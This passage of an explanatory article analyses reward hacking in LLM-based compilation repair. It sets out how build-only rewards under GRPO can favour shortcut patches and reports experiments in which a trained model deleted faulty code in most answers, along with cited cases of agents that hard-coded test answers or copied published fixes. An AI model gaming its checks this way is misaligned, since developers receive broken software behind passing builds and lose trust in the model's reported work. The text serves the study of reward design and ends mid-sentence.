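# Reward hacking in automated program repair: when a passing build rewards repairs that change behaviour

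## What a build checks and how repair agents learn from it

In automated program repair, a tool fixes software faults instead of a human programmer. The tool receives a failing program, proposes a change to the source code (a patch), and runs a check to see whether the failure is gone. Early tools searched through large numbers of small edits or applied templates that programmers had written for common mistakes. Recent work mostly uses large language models, often as agents that read files, edit them and run commands over many steps before submitting a patch. Developers also train these agents on the outcome of the check. A patch that passes is rewarded, and training makes the choices that led to it more likely. If a wrong patch passes, the model therefore learns to write more patches like it.

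Reward hacking means getting a high reward without achieving what the designers wanted the reward to measure. For example, an agent can often make broken code compile by deleting the part that the compiler rejects. If the reward depends only on whether the code builds, the deletion gets the same reward as a proper repair.

### Two kinds of broken program

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a machine can run. In a language such as C++, it first checks that the text is well formed, that every name has a declaration, and that each function call supplies the right number and types of arguments. If a check fails, the compiler prints an error and produces no program. A build automatically compiles a program's files and assembles them. In some projects the build also runs tests, but in the two compilation repair studies most relevant here it only compiles. A test suite is a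 set of small programs that run parts of the software on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones.

When a program runs but has a bug, a failing test can show a repair tool what the program does wrong, but a broken build leaves no program to run. *CCrepairBench* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of C++ compilation errors, defines the repair of such errors as a mapping from faulty code and the compiler's messages to corrected code. The corrected code must compile, and it should preserve the original code's intent, which rules out deleting the offending lines. A compiler can verify only that the code compiles.

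Training against tests is more common. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) describes coding agents as learning directly from programmatic test suites. Tests are imperfect, since an overfitting patch can pass them all and still be wrong on other inputs, but they at least execute the program. Li, Su and colleagues had no tests to train on in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026). They used C and C++ compilation failures from an internal build system, where the only executable feedback was whether the code compiled.

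They write C for this observable signal and S for actual success, meaning that the patch repairs the intended error. A patch with C = 0 cannot be a valid repair, but a wrong patch can also have C = 1. Li and colleagues call such feedback weak, and it is also a shallow execution signal. Repeating the build doesn't help, because the signal is incomplete rather than noisy.

### From an error log to a reward

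In Li and colleagues' set-up, the agent works in an isolated container on a copy of the repository that it can change freely. It starts with the compiler's error log and the most recent change to each source file mentioned in the log. It can view and edit files, run shell commands, use a build tool that returns any remaining errors, keep a task list, and end the attempt. It has at most 50 steps. Finding where to make the repair is much of the work. The median repository has 1,339 source files and about 308,000 lines of code, while the median repair changes three lines in one file, and nearly half of the repairs are in files that the compiler did not directly report.

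A rollout is one complete attempt at a repair. For each failing build, the training system runs eight rollouts from the same starting point, which differ because the model samples its output randomly. The system gives each finished rollout a numerical score, called the reward. It then adjusts the model so that choices made in rollouts that scored above their group's average become more likely, and choices made in those below it become less likely. This is the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Sun and colleagues also use, though their model writes the corrected code in one go and has no tools.

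A build-only reward is 1 if the code builds and 0 if it does not. Li and colleagues instruct their agent not to break the code's original logic, but a build cannot detect whether the agent followed that instruction. If one rollout repairs a function call, another deletes it, and both versions build, both receive the same score and training reinforces both.

### A call that no longer compiles

Suppose one team maintains a function that looks up tax rates, and another team's invoicing code calls it. Tax rates change over time, so the first team adds a parameter for the year. The invoicing code stops compiling, even though nobody has changed it.

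```cpp
// tax.h, maintained by another team
// was: double tax_rate(const std::string& region);
double tax_rate(const std::string& region, int year);

// invoice.cpp
double total_due(const Invoice& inv) {
    double rate = 0.20;               // fallback: no region on record
    if (!inv.region.empty()) {
        rate = tax_rate(inv.region);  // error: too few arguments
    }
    return inv.net * (1.0 + rate);
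}
```

The genuine fix passes the invoice's year to the function. The table compares this fix with three shortcut repairs, which satisfy the check without fixing the fault. The totals are for a current invoice of 100, first in a region with a 10% rate and then with no region on record.

| Repair | Edit | Total with a region | Total without a region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine fix | `rate = tax_rate(inv.region, inv.year);` | 110 | 120 |
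| Call commented out | `// rate = tax_rate(inv.region);` | 120 | 120 |
| Function replaced by a stub | the whole body becomes `return 0.0;` | 0 | 0 |
| Early return | `return inv.net;` in place of the call | 100 | 120 |

All four versions build, and a build-only reward gives each of them 1. They would not be equally easy to catch afterwards. A stub, which is a placeholder that keeps a function's name and does none of its work, bills every customer zero, and somebody will notice that quickly. Commenting out the call is worse in this respect, since the fallback rate now applies to everyone and the totals still look like totals. The early return drops the tax for every customer with a region and leaves the other invoices correct, so a spot check on the wrong invoice would find nothing. (A return placed above the faulty call would not help the agent, because the compiler also checks code that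 can never run. The return has to replace the call.)

Li and colleagues name these same three patterns as shortcuts that a binary compilation reward can score the same as genuine fixes. In one of Sun and colleagues' training runs, a model with no reward for meaning turned largely to deletion. Deletion is not always wrong, however. If the tax team had withdrawn the lookup for good, the developers might have wanted the call removed. Whether an edit is a shortcut depends on what the program is for, which the compiler has no information about.

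### Changed compared with what?

Code that does not build has no running behaviour, so a repair can only change behaviour relative to some other version of the program. That baseline can be either the last version that built or the developer's own later fix, known as the reference repair.

A patch can be correct when judged against the last version that built and wrong when judged against the developer's fix. The old `tax_rate` returned the current rate for every invoice, whatever its date. For an invoice of 100 from 2019, when the region's rate was 8%, the last version that built gives 110 and the developer's fix gives 108. A repair that always passes the current year to the function also gives 110, so it preserves the old behaviour, while the developer's fix changes it. But that repair is wrong when judged against the developer's fix, and it also defeats the tax team's reason for adding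 the parameter.

A repair is therefore best defined as behaviour-changing if the repaired program's output or side effects differ from the baseline's on some input, and removing the fault does not require that difference. Side effects include writing a file or sending a message. Where the developer's fix exists, it is the better baseline because it records what the people responsible for the code wanted after the upstream change. An agent working on a fresh failure has no such fix, so the baseline has to be the last version that built, and someone must judge which differences the upstream change requires.

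The developer's fix needs some cleaning before it can be used this way. Li and colleagues point out that a commit often mixes the repair with new features, refactoring or style changes. They had a language model cut each commit down to a "minimal sufficient repair", without adding or rewriting anything, and then confirmed that the result compiled. This is sensible, but the check is itself a build, so it would not catch the removal of a line that the program can compile without but needs in order to work correctly.

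An LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a repair is acceptable, then compares the agent's patch with the trimmed fix by meaning rather than wording. Its instructions require that the repair produce the same output for the same input and leave the program's logical flow and computation unchanged. Read literally, the second requirement is stricter than the definition above, which allows a repair to compute the same totals in a different way.

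A harder case arises when an agent writes the correct call with both arguments but, in the same patch, lowers the fallback rate from 0.20 to 0. The compilation error is gone and every invoice with a region is right, but invoices without a region now carry no tax. The agent did fix the fault, so this is not a shortcut repair. It is a behaviour-changing repair, because nothing about the new parameter required a different fallback. Li and colleagues found similar cases when people checked 400 patches that the judge had already labelled. In seven of them, the judge had accepted an unrelated change of behaviour, such as a different fallback or extra logging, that the human reviewers did not accept. The judge may have accepted these changes partly because its instructions restrict the comparison to modifications related to the compilation error. Extra logging counts as a side effect under the definition,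 though in many programs nobody would mind it.

### Hacking, mistakes and excess

A repair agent can learn to hack its reward without intending to. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as the discovery of an effective way to obtain reward that the designers did not intend. The agent is often optimising the objective exactly as they specified it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise explains that a policy, the model's learned way of acting, optimises the implemented reward rather than the purpose behind it. If deleting a call scores 1, training makes deletion more likely, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

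Reward hacking and behaviour change can also occur separately. In the fallback example, the repair changed behaviour although the reward did nothing to encourage it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes the reverse case, in which agents downloaded a project's published fix and built their patch from it. Such a patch may be entirely correct, but using the published fix is still reward hacking because the reward was supposed to measure whether the agent could work out the repair from the bug report and the code it had.

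Some researchers classify reward hacking by what the agent does. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts altering the tests as reward hacking even if the agent's final answer is correct, but doesn't count reading them. This rule works when the agent has clear prohibitions to break. It is less useful for repairing a broken build, where the agent's whole job is to edit source code and the classification has to depend on what the edit did.

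An honest mistake is harder to distinguish from a hack. Suppose the agent supplies the missing year but takes it from the payment due date instead of the invoice date. The patch builds, receives the full reward and is sometimes wrong. Unlike the shortcuts, it addresses the compiler error, and a better reward would not remove the mistake if it came from missing knowledge of which date to use. A habit of deleting calls, by contrast, should grow under a build-only reward and shrink once deletions are no longer rewarded. The two differ in their patterns over many rollouts, so a single patch often will not show whether it is a mistake or a hack.

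Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) ran into this difficulty in *SpecBench*, where agents wrote whole programs against a visible test suite. They measure reward hacking as the gap between an agent's pass rates on visible and hidden tests. One agent wrote a C "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the visible tests, and it passed 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. In a database task, agents wrote each feature separately and the features failed in combination, so they passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues do not consider the database case deliberate, and they found deliberate exploits to be rare, but their measure counts both. One could object that the database case is just poor programming. They also found larger gaps in weaker models, as one would expect if lack of skill explained a good part of the gaps.

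Over-editing is a separate fault, which Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) define in *When Models Edit Too Much* as a functionally correct repair that changes more code than the minimal fix requires. In their leading example, the bug needed a one-line correction, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. Both versions pass all five tests. Over-editing makes more work for whoever has to read the patch, a burden that *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) also stresses. The two faults can overlap. Among 530 passing repairs with very large edits, Zhu and colleagues found that 34.7% changed outputs, side effects or the way the code modifies its data. But the size of a patch is a poor guide to whether it is a shortcut, since commenting out the tax lookup takes only two characters.

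### The warning from Li and colleagues

In the broader-impacts note to their May 2026 paper, Li and colleagues expect more reliable repair agents to save developers effort on routine build failures. They also warn that agents without semantic validation (any check of whether a repair preserves intended behaviour), or without control over their training signals, may still produce behaviour-changing repairs if they rely only on shallow execution signals. For practical use they recommend deployment in stages, with sandboxing (running the agent where it cannot touch live systems), provenance tracking, semantic validation and human code review where necessary. Provenance tracking records what produced a change, from which inputs, and which checks it passed.

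The note is only a few sentences long and gives no procedure for any of these safeguards. The paper's experiments are mainly relevant to semantic validation, because the LLM judge's verdict made up half of the reward in the main training runs. The agents worked in sandboxes as part of the research setup, but the experiments did not test sandboxing. Li and colleagues put no trained agent into production, and they report no data on provenance tracking or on requiring human review before deployment.

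## Theory: why a reward for building can favour the wrong repair

A build-only reward gives a shortcut the same score as a genuine fix. Training can still change the balance between them, because that balance also depends on how often the model produces each kind of repair and on which other rollouts GRPO compares each repair with.

### The build rate and the repair rate

In Li and colleagues' notation, S (a correct repair) implies C (a successful build), but C does not imply S. Every patch therefore fails to build, builds but is wrong, or is correct. Over many attempts this gives:

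build rate = rate of correct repairs + rate of wrong repairs that build

Training on C alone pushes up the left-hand side, and the increase can come from either term on the right. Suppose one model correctly repairs 30% of broken builds and leaves the rest broken, while another correctly repairs 10% and gets a further 80% to build by deleting code. The second model scores much higher under a build-only reward, 90% against 30%, although it correctly repairs a third as many builds.

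Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, base their formal definition on reversals of this kind. They take two reward functions and a set of policies, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns under each function. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

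Otherwise the pair is unhackable. If J₁ is the build rate and J₂ is the rate of correct repairs, the two models above make the pair hackable.

A reward for building can favour an agent that makes fewer correct repairs when the reward is averaged over attempts or tasks. Two broken builds are enough for this to happen. An agent that repairs one and gives up on the other achieves one passing build and one correct repair, while an agent that deletes the faulty code in both achieves two passing builds but no correct repair. The reward cannot favour a wrong patch over a correct one in a single comparison, because a correct patch always builds and a wrong one can at best tie with it.

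Skalse and colleagues use a household robot to illustrate how much a reward can safely leave out. The robot can clean three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, no reversal is possible. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two. Intuitively, an omission is harmless if everything left out matters no more in total than any single thing the reward includes. A build-only reward omits what the program does, which is most of what its developers care about.

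Their main theorem is more pessimistic. It applies when the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes every small adjustment to some policy's action probabilities. Two reward functions are then unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them scores every policy the same. For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists, under a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later corrected. Neither result establishes whether a build reward is hackable for a repair agent. A language model has a fixed number of parameters and can represent only some of the possible policies, so the premise of the main theorem probably fails. The finite result guarantees that some proxy is safe, but that proxy need not be the build. The example with two broken builds does not depend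 on either theorem.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, since a pair counts as hackable even if no training run would ever reach the bad policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, which here would be the model before training. Hacking means that the best policy under the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

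The build signal passes the correlation test when applied to finished repairs. Because S implies C, the covariance between them is P(S = 1) × (1 − P(C = 1)), which is positive for any model that makes some correct repairs and some patches that do not build. If 25% of patches are correct and 62.5% build, the correlation is 0.45. If training then moved the model to 5% correct and 95% building, the correlation would fall to 0.05. Someone who checked only the starting model would have judged the build signal a reasonable proxy and had no warning of this drop.

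The tie also arises under the alternative definition. A model that always repairs correctly and a model that always deletes code both produce code that builds every time, so both are best policies under a build-only reward. Because the reward is the same for both, whether training leads towards repairing or deleting depends on the training method and on what the model tends to write.

### Three reward rules under GRPO

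*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the basic version of the method, every token (a word or part of a word) the model wrote in a rollout gets the same advantage. If an agent reads the right files, then deletes the call, and the rollout gets a positive advantage, training reinforces both the reading and the deletion.

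The table gives the reward for each outcome under three rules. Li and colleagues use the layered rule in their main training runs, and the gated rule is a simplified version of Sun and colleagues' rule.

| Reward rule | Does not build | Builds but is wrong | Correct repair | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build-only | 0 | 1 | 1 | C |
| Layered | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | (C + S) ÷ 2 |
| Gated | 0 | 0 | 1 | S |

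Nobody can observe S directly during training, so an LLM judge supplies it. The following calculations assume the judge is always right, although no real judge is.

Two invented groups each contain eight rollouts. The mixed group has two genuine fixes, three shortcuts and three failures, meaning patches that do not build. The other group has no genuine fixes, three shortcuts and five failures. In the mixed group, the build-only reward is 1 for the five patches that build and 0 for the three that do not, so the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. A shortcut's advantage is therefore (1 − 0.625) ÷ 0.484, or +0.77. The other figures are calculated in the same way.

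| Reward rule | Mixed group: genuine fix | Mixed group: shortcut | Mixed group: failure | No genuine fix: shortcut | No genuine fix: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build-only | +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Layered | +1.44 | +0.16 | −1.12 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Gated | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |

(These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by eight. Dividing by seven instead would shrink them all by about 6% and change no sign.)

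In the mixed group, the layered rule strongly separates genuine fixes from shortcuts, but it still makes shortcuts slightly more likely. In a group with g genuine fixes, s shortcuts and f failures, the mean reward is (g + 0.5s) ÷ (g + s + f). The layered rule reinforces shortcuts when their reward of 0.5 is above this mean, which happens exactly when failures outnumber genuine fixes (f > g), however many shortcuts there are. Most groups will meet this condition while the model is still poor at the task.

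A designer could give a smaller reward to a patch that merely builds. If the partial credit is c instead of 0.5, a shortcut has a positive advantage only when c is greater than g ÷ (g + f). In a group of eight with at least one genuine fix and one shortcut, that fraction is at least 1/7, so a credit of 0.1 would discourage shortcuts in every such group. The lower credit would make no difference in a group without a genuine fix.

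### When no rollout is correct

In the group without a genuine fix, the layered rewards are half the build-only rewards. Their mean and standard deviation are halved too, so the advantages are identical. The designer meant 0.5 as half marks, but it is the highest reward in this group, and GRPO gives a shortcut the same advantage, +1.29, as it would for full marks. Partial credit of 0.1 or 0.001 would also give +1.29. Implementations often add a tiny constant to the standard deviation before dividing by it, but this matters only when the credit is close to that constant.

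*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that receive a small extra reward at each step. When every attempt in a group fails and the extra reward accounts for most of the remaining differences, normalisation cancels the coefficient meant to keep it small. The extra reward stops contributing there once it hardly varies within the group. A build-only reward likewise stops contributing if all eight rollouts take shortcuts, because every advantage is then zero and training does nothing to move the model back towards genuine fixes.

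Some variants of GRPO omit the division by the standard deviation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on errors in the programs that score model outputs, describes one called Dr. GRPO. In the group without a genuine fix, a shortcut's advantage would then be 0.625 under the build-only rule and 0.3125 under the layered rule. Halving the shortcut's reward would therefore halve its advantage, but training would still favour the shortcut.

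The gated rule avoids this problem because it gives all eight rollouts zero, but the model then learns nothing from the group. *DAPO* (2025), a system for large-scale training, handles such groups by sampling more tasks than it needs and discarding those on which the outputs are all right or all wrong. *COPO* (2025) objects that this wastes many samples, especially with small models, where groups with no correct output can make up the majority. Discarding a group also doesn't help the model learn that task. If the model never repairs a certain kind of failure, it can learn to do so under the gated rule only through what it learns on other tasks.

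*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) shows algebraically why a second reward component restores learning when every answer in a group is equally correct. The variance of the summed reward includes the variance of each component, so differences in the second component still produce a gradient. That paper uses a reward for diverse answers as the second component, while the layered rule uses the build. Li and colleagues keep the 0.5 level partly because correct repairs are scarce early in training.

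Whether partial credit for building helps depends on which wrong patches build. Some are near misses, such as a call that takes the year from the wrong date, and reinforcing them moves the model closer to a correct repair. Even a poor patch that builds may come from a rollout in which the agent edited files properly, ran the build tool and stopped at a sensible point. But if most of the wrong patches are deletions, partial credit trains the model to delete. The layered rule gives near misses and deletions the same 0.5. The gated rule does not reward deletions for building, but in the mixed group it penalises a near miss as heavily as a patch that does not build. The choice may matter little for a capable model. In one comparison by Li and colleagues, the layered rule and a strict rule like the gated one finished half a percentage point apart in correct repairs.

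### A gate that pays for code that does not build

Sun and colleagues' actual rule differs from the simplified gate in one respect. The judge classifies the repair first. If it classifies the repair as genuine, the repair earns 0.5, plus another 0.5 if the code compiles. Any other repair earns nothing. A patch classified as genuine therefore earns 0.5 even if it does not compile, although such a patch cannot be a correct repair.

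Rewarding a failed patch that the judge calls genuine can teach the model something useful, since the patch might pass the right arguments to the function and only miss a semicolon. But it can also reward the judge's mistakes, and normalisation magnifies them. If the judge wrongly calls one failure genuine and the other seven rollouts in the group earn nothing, that failure gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. The gated rule discourages shortcuts only when the judge recognises them, so a shortcut mistaken for a genuine fix would also get +2.65 if it were the only rollout in its group to earn a reward.

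Li and colleagues run the judge only after the code compiles, so no judge error can earn a reward for a broken build. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey by Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), describes a similar order in Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good reasoning only after the code has executed successfully. The survey also recommends execution as the main reward for program repair whenever developers can test the patches, with other signals added to make sparse pass-or-fail feedback more informative. For broken builds without tests, following that advice means using the build result as the main reward.

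### Why shortcuts may come first

A build-only reward gives shortcuts and genuine fixes the same advantage, but the ratio between them can still change. Suppose a simple model has one adjustable score for each type of outcome, and a higher score makes that type more likely. A policy-gradient update, the kind GRPO is based on, changes each score in proportion to the type's current probability multiplied by its advantage. With the proportions of the mixed group, the shortcut score rises by 0.375 × 0.77, or 0.29, and the genuine-fix score by 0.25 × 0.77, or 0.19. Because shortcuts started out more common, they gain ground on genuine fixes with every such step. A real model's parameters affect all its outputs at once, so this is only a sketch, but it shows how a model can come to favour shortcuts even when both types receive the same reward.

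The initial proportions therefore matter a great deal. The best evidence on how rare correct patches can be comes from older repair tools. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) examined two, SPR and Prophet, which generate candidate patches from templates and run a test suite on each. They tested 16 search configurations on 69 defects in eight large open-source programs. For 45 defects, none of the search spaces contained a correct patch. For 15 of the other 24, each search space contained at most one, and the largest number for any defect was four.

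Most of the programs typically had hundreds of times as many plausible patches, which pass every test whether or not they are correct, as correct ones, and some had up to a thousand times as many. For the PHP interpreter, the ratio was only in the tens, which Long and Rinard attribute to its test suite having about ten times as many tests as any of the others. They also found that a larger search space contained more correct patches, but the tools often found fewer of them, partly because they found a plausible but wrong patch first and stopped searching.

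A program must build before it can pass any test, so a build is a weaker check than a test suite and should let through even more wrong patches. Long and Rinard's ratios do not carry over directly, though, because their programs already compiled and many compilation errors have an obvious remedy. More importantly, a language model does not pick edits at random. In 2016, Prophet already learned from past human patches which candidates to try first, and the first patch to pass the tests was correct for 15 of the 19 defects that had a correct patch in its standard search space. The figure for SPR, which ordered candidates by hand-written rules, was 11. A model trained on large amounts of good code may start with a strong tendency towards genuine fixes, in which case it could still favour them when wrong patches earn the same reward.

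Another reason to expect shortcuts on harder failures is that the genuine fix takes more work than a deletion. An agent repairing the tax call has to find the new declaration, work out what the second argument means and locate the right date in the invoice, whereas deleting the call requires only the line number from the error log. Deletion also works in much the same way on thousands of unrelated errors, while the genuine fix is different each time. Training can therefore reinforce deletion across many tasks, including ones the model cannot yet repair.

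An earlier idealised analysis showed that GRPO makes a model more likely to succeed than the model it started from. *Checking the Checkers* states that, because this analysis holds for any reward of 0 or 1, "success" means whatever the checking program accepts, including wrong answers it accepts by mistake.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a small experiment in which this happened quickly. The starting model's outputs passed the check 69.5% of the time and were correct 30.5% of the time. After GRPO training on only 320 sampled responses, 99.4% passed and 2.2% were correct, and both rates moved in the same directions in all five repetitions. A second starting model ended with 98.8% passing and 0.5% correct. But in both cases, more than half of the outputs that passed were already wrong before this training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GRPO can amplify a fault that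 is already common, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the fault is rare.

### Why no procedure can compute S for every program

No exact test for S can work for all programs, which rules out the obvious remedy in general. Such a test would compare the repaired program with the reference repair and report whether they always behave the same. If one existed, we could apply it to two small functions, given any program P and any input x. The first function returns 0. The second runs P on x, discards the result and then returns 0. The two behave identically exactly when P eventually stops on x, because otherwise the second never returns. We could therefore use the test to determine whether any program stops on any input, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

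Real computers have finite memory, so one could in principle check every case, but this is rarely feasible. A function of just two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs.

Turing's result rules out a procedure that correctly decides, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same. It still allows checks that sometimes return "unknown" and checks that work only on certain programs. Proving that two programs differ can be easy, since one input is enough. For example, the patch that lowers the fallback tax rate to zero gives 100 instead of 120 for an invoice without a region. Proving that two programs behave the same is harder, but tools can do it for some restricted kinds of code, such as short functions without loops that work on fixed-size integers. Many repairs are also small enough for a person to judge. Long and Rinard acknowledge that deciding whether a patch is correct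 can be difficult or even ill-defined, but in their benchmark it was neither, because the correct patches were small and matched the developers' own.

A new failure has no reference repair, so even a perfect equivalence test would need somebody to specify which program the repair should be equivalent to.

### A shortcut has to be sampled first

GRPO learns only from outputs that the current model produces. If no rollout ever deletes a call, no reward rule can directly reinforce deletion. The theory gives conditions under which shortcuts would spread, but cannot show that a particular model will produce any. Skalse and colleagues state explicitly that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to lead to hacking.

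Even a rare shortcut can appear during training. If a model takes a shortcut in 1% of its rollouts, about 7.7% of groups of eight will contain at least one. Li and colleagues trained on 1,110 broken builds, so one pass would produce about 86 such groups. At one shortcut in 10,000 rollouts, the expected number falls to slightly less than one group per pass. A shortcut that builds also gets a larger advantage when fewer of the other rollouts in its group build. If it is the only one of eight to build on a hard failure, a build-only reward gives it the maximum advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone genuine fix would receive.

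Other parts of the training method slow the spread of deletion. The GRPO objective in *DeepSeekMath* limits how much each update can gain from changing a token's probability, and it penalises the model for drifting from a reference version of itself. Both restraints apply to shortcuts and genuine fixes alike, so a setting strict enough to stop a model from learning deletion could also stop it from learning to repair. The formulas do not predict how quickly deletion would spread from one kind of error to another, or whether training would end before it did.

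## Training experiments: what agents learn when only the build is rewarded

Three research groups have trained repair models on a reward that depended only on the build. One model learned to delete faulty code almost every time. The second model's output compiled more often for a while and then less often, and the model did not get better at repair. The third improved over 1,000 training steps, but by step 3,000 it was removing validation code to make builds pass.

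### A small model that learned to delete

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, on short C++ programs. They took a list of compiler errors from Microsoft's documentation and had a larger model write programs to trigger each one. They kept only the programs whose compiler output matched the intended error. Each program was self-contained, and the model's answers were limited to 2,048 tokens. The model made one pass through the data, with eight attempts at each program.

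An LLM judge classifies each repair as a genuine fix, a trivial deletion, an excessive modification or an invalid fix. The table shows how often the model's repairs compiled and how often the judge classified them as genuine fixes.

| Training | Compiled | Judged a genuine fix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 49.9% |
| Imitation of a larger model's repairs | 75.2% | 62.1% |
| GRPO with the gated reward | 81.9% | 70.8% |
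| GRPO with no reward for the judge's verdict | 97.0% | 0.9% |

With the gated reward, the small model did about as well as an untrained 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. Without a reward for the verdict, its code compiled more often than that of any other model in the study, including several with 70 billion parameters or more, but it repaired almost nothing. Sun and colleagues found that deleting code accounted for 96% of its successful compilations, or about 93% of all its answers.

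Sun and colleagues say they set the judge's part of the reward to zero in this run. But their formula gives code the compilation bonus only if the judge's part is above zero, so a literal zero would have removed the whole reward and left nothing to learn from. The compile rate rose to 97%, so they must have dropped that condition and rewarded compilation alone.

The collapse is surprising in one respect, because before training about 50% of the model's answers were genuine fixes and only about 14% compiled without being genuine. If each type of repair had grown in proportion to how common it already was, as in the sketch in the theory section, genuine fixes should have remained more common.

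A likely explanation is that the model has to choose an approach before it knows whether the result will compile. This model's attempts at a real repair failed to compile roughly a third of the time, while deleting the faulty code almost always compiles. A successful repair and a successful deletion earn the same reward, but deletion earns more on average because it fails less often. Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, training should push a model less strongly towards deletion when the model is already good at repair.

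They also varied how the total reward of 1 was split between the judge's verdict and compilation. Giving 0.9 to the verdict produced almost the same result as an even split, with 81.1% compiling and 69.4% genuine. Giving it 0.1 produced 33.5% compiling and 27.6% genuine, both far below the untrained model. Sun and colleagues do not explain this drop, and the reward rule does not obviously account for it. If the gate was in place, a repair still had to be judged genuine to earn anything. If it was not, 0.9 of the reward came from compiling, and the compile rate should have risen instead of almost halving. A fall in both figures looks more like a failed training run than a learned shortcut, but one result per setting is too little to confirm that. It is also too little to establish that repairs improve steadily as the judge's verdict gets more weight.

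The same kind of judge supplied both the reward and the final score. A model trained to satisfy a judge can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which also inflates the final score, so the true rate of genuine fixes may be lower than 70.8%. The 0.9% from the build-only run is much more reliable, because that run did not reward the model for the judge's approval, and the same kind of judge had accepted half of the untrained model's repairs. Sun and colleagues repeated the gated training on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, whose rate of genuine fixes rose from 32.8% to 58.2%, but they report a build-only run only for the larger model.

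### A repository agent that stalled

Li and colleagues, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Sun Yat-sen University and Tencent, trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, a model with 30 billion parameters, as an agent on real repositories. They started with 12,618 compilation failures and kept 1,510 after removing duplicates, failures for which they could not verify a trimmed reference repair, and training examples that were too easy. They used 1,110 for training and 400 for evaluation.

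They also removed failures that the developers had repaired purely by deleting code, reasoning that such changes are more often refactoring than repair. This makes it easier to mark a deletion as wrong, but an agent trained on this data gets little practice at recognising when developers do want code deleted.

In the build-only run, the agent started from the untrained model and received a reward of 1 for any patch that compiled. The compile rate rose sharply at first and then declined. The share of patches that compiled and matched the reference repair in meaning stagnated or fell slightly, on both the training failures and the evaluation set. Li and colleagues plot these results but give no final figures in the text. They conclude that comparing rollouts on compilation alone had favoured shortcuts.

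This is weaker evidence of reward hacking than Sun and colleagues' result. Li and colleagues did not report how many of the patches were deletions, stubs or early returns. If the agent had found a shortcut as dependable as deletion was for the small model, its compile rate should have stayed high. More of the agent's edit commands also failed, which happens when the text to be replaced does not exactly match the file, so a general loss of skill may explain part of the decline.

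Other runs by Li and colleagues show that this can happen without a build-only reward. In two of them they kept the layered reward and added a second training signal that pulled the agent's wording towards that of a copy of the model that had hints. These agents produced correct repairs about 36% and 35% of the time on the evaluation set, against 48% for the same training without the extra signal. Their compile rates were about 77% and 75%, against 88%. One of the two had learned to end its attempts too soon and submit unfinished repairs, so a falling compile rate can have causes other than shortcuts.

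For a later human check of the judge, Li and colleagues drew 50 patches that the judge had accepted from the build-only agent's attempts at the 400 evaluation failures. The judge must therefore have accepted at least 12.5% of the agent's attempts, compared with 0.9% for Sun and colleagues' model, which limits how far the agent can have drifted. The real figure was probably much closer to the untrained model's 38.5%, because the curve only stagnated or fell slightly.

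### Partial credit and scores for single steps

Li and colleagues' main experiment used the layered reward from the start. After 239 training steps, they split training into three runs. One kept the layered reward, another switched to a binary reward equivalent to the simplified gated rule, and the third kept the layered reward and added scores for the individual steps within each rollout. The last column of the table is calculated from Li and colleagues' percentages.

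| Training after step 239 | Compiled | Compiled and judged correct | Compiled but judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered reward | 86.25% | 48.0% | 153 of 345 (44%) |
| Binary reward | 84.25% | 47.5% | 147 of 337 (44%) |
| Layered reward with step scores | 89.75% | 53.0% | 147 of 359 (41%) |

The gap in correct repairs between the layered and binary rewards is two failures out of 400, which is too small to mean much. Li and colleagues report two compile rates for the layered run that differ by six patches, 87.75% in the comparison with the binary run and 86.25% in the comparison with the step scores. The agent's behaviour is better evidence against the binary reward. With that reward, 71.7% of its edit commands succeeded, compared with 79.1% with the layered reward, and it more often ran out of steps before submitting anything.

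The binary run also followed 239 steps of layered training. Partial credit should help most in those early steps, so this comparison cannot show whether a strict reward would have worked from the start. Sun and colleagues did use a strict reward from the start, but their model already produced a genuine fix about half the time.

The step scores made a clearer difference. With them, training no longer treats every step in a rollout alike, as ordinary GRPO does. Li and colleagues had the judge read each rollout that compiled and give every step a score from 0 to 1, according to whether it moved the repair in the right direction and produced new information. Opening the same file again scores low, for instance, while running the build scores higher. The scores do not change the reward of the rollout. They change how strongly training reinforces each step within it:

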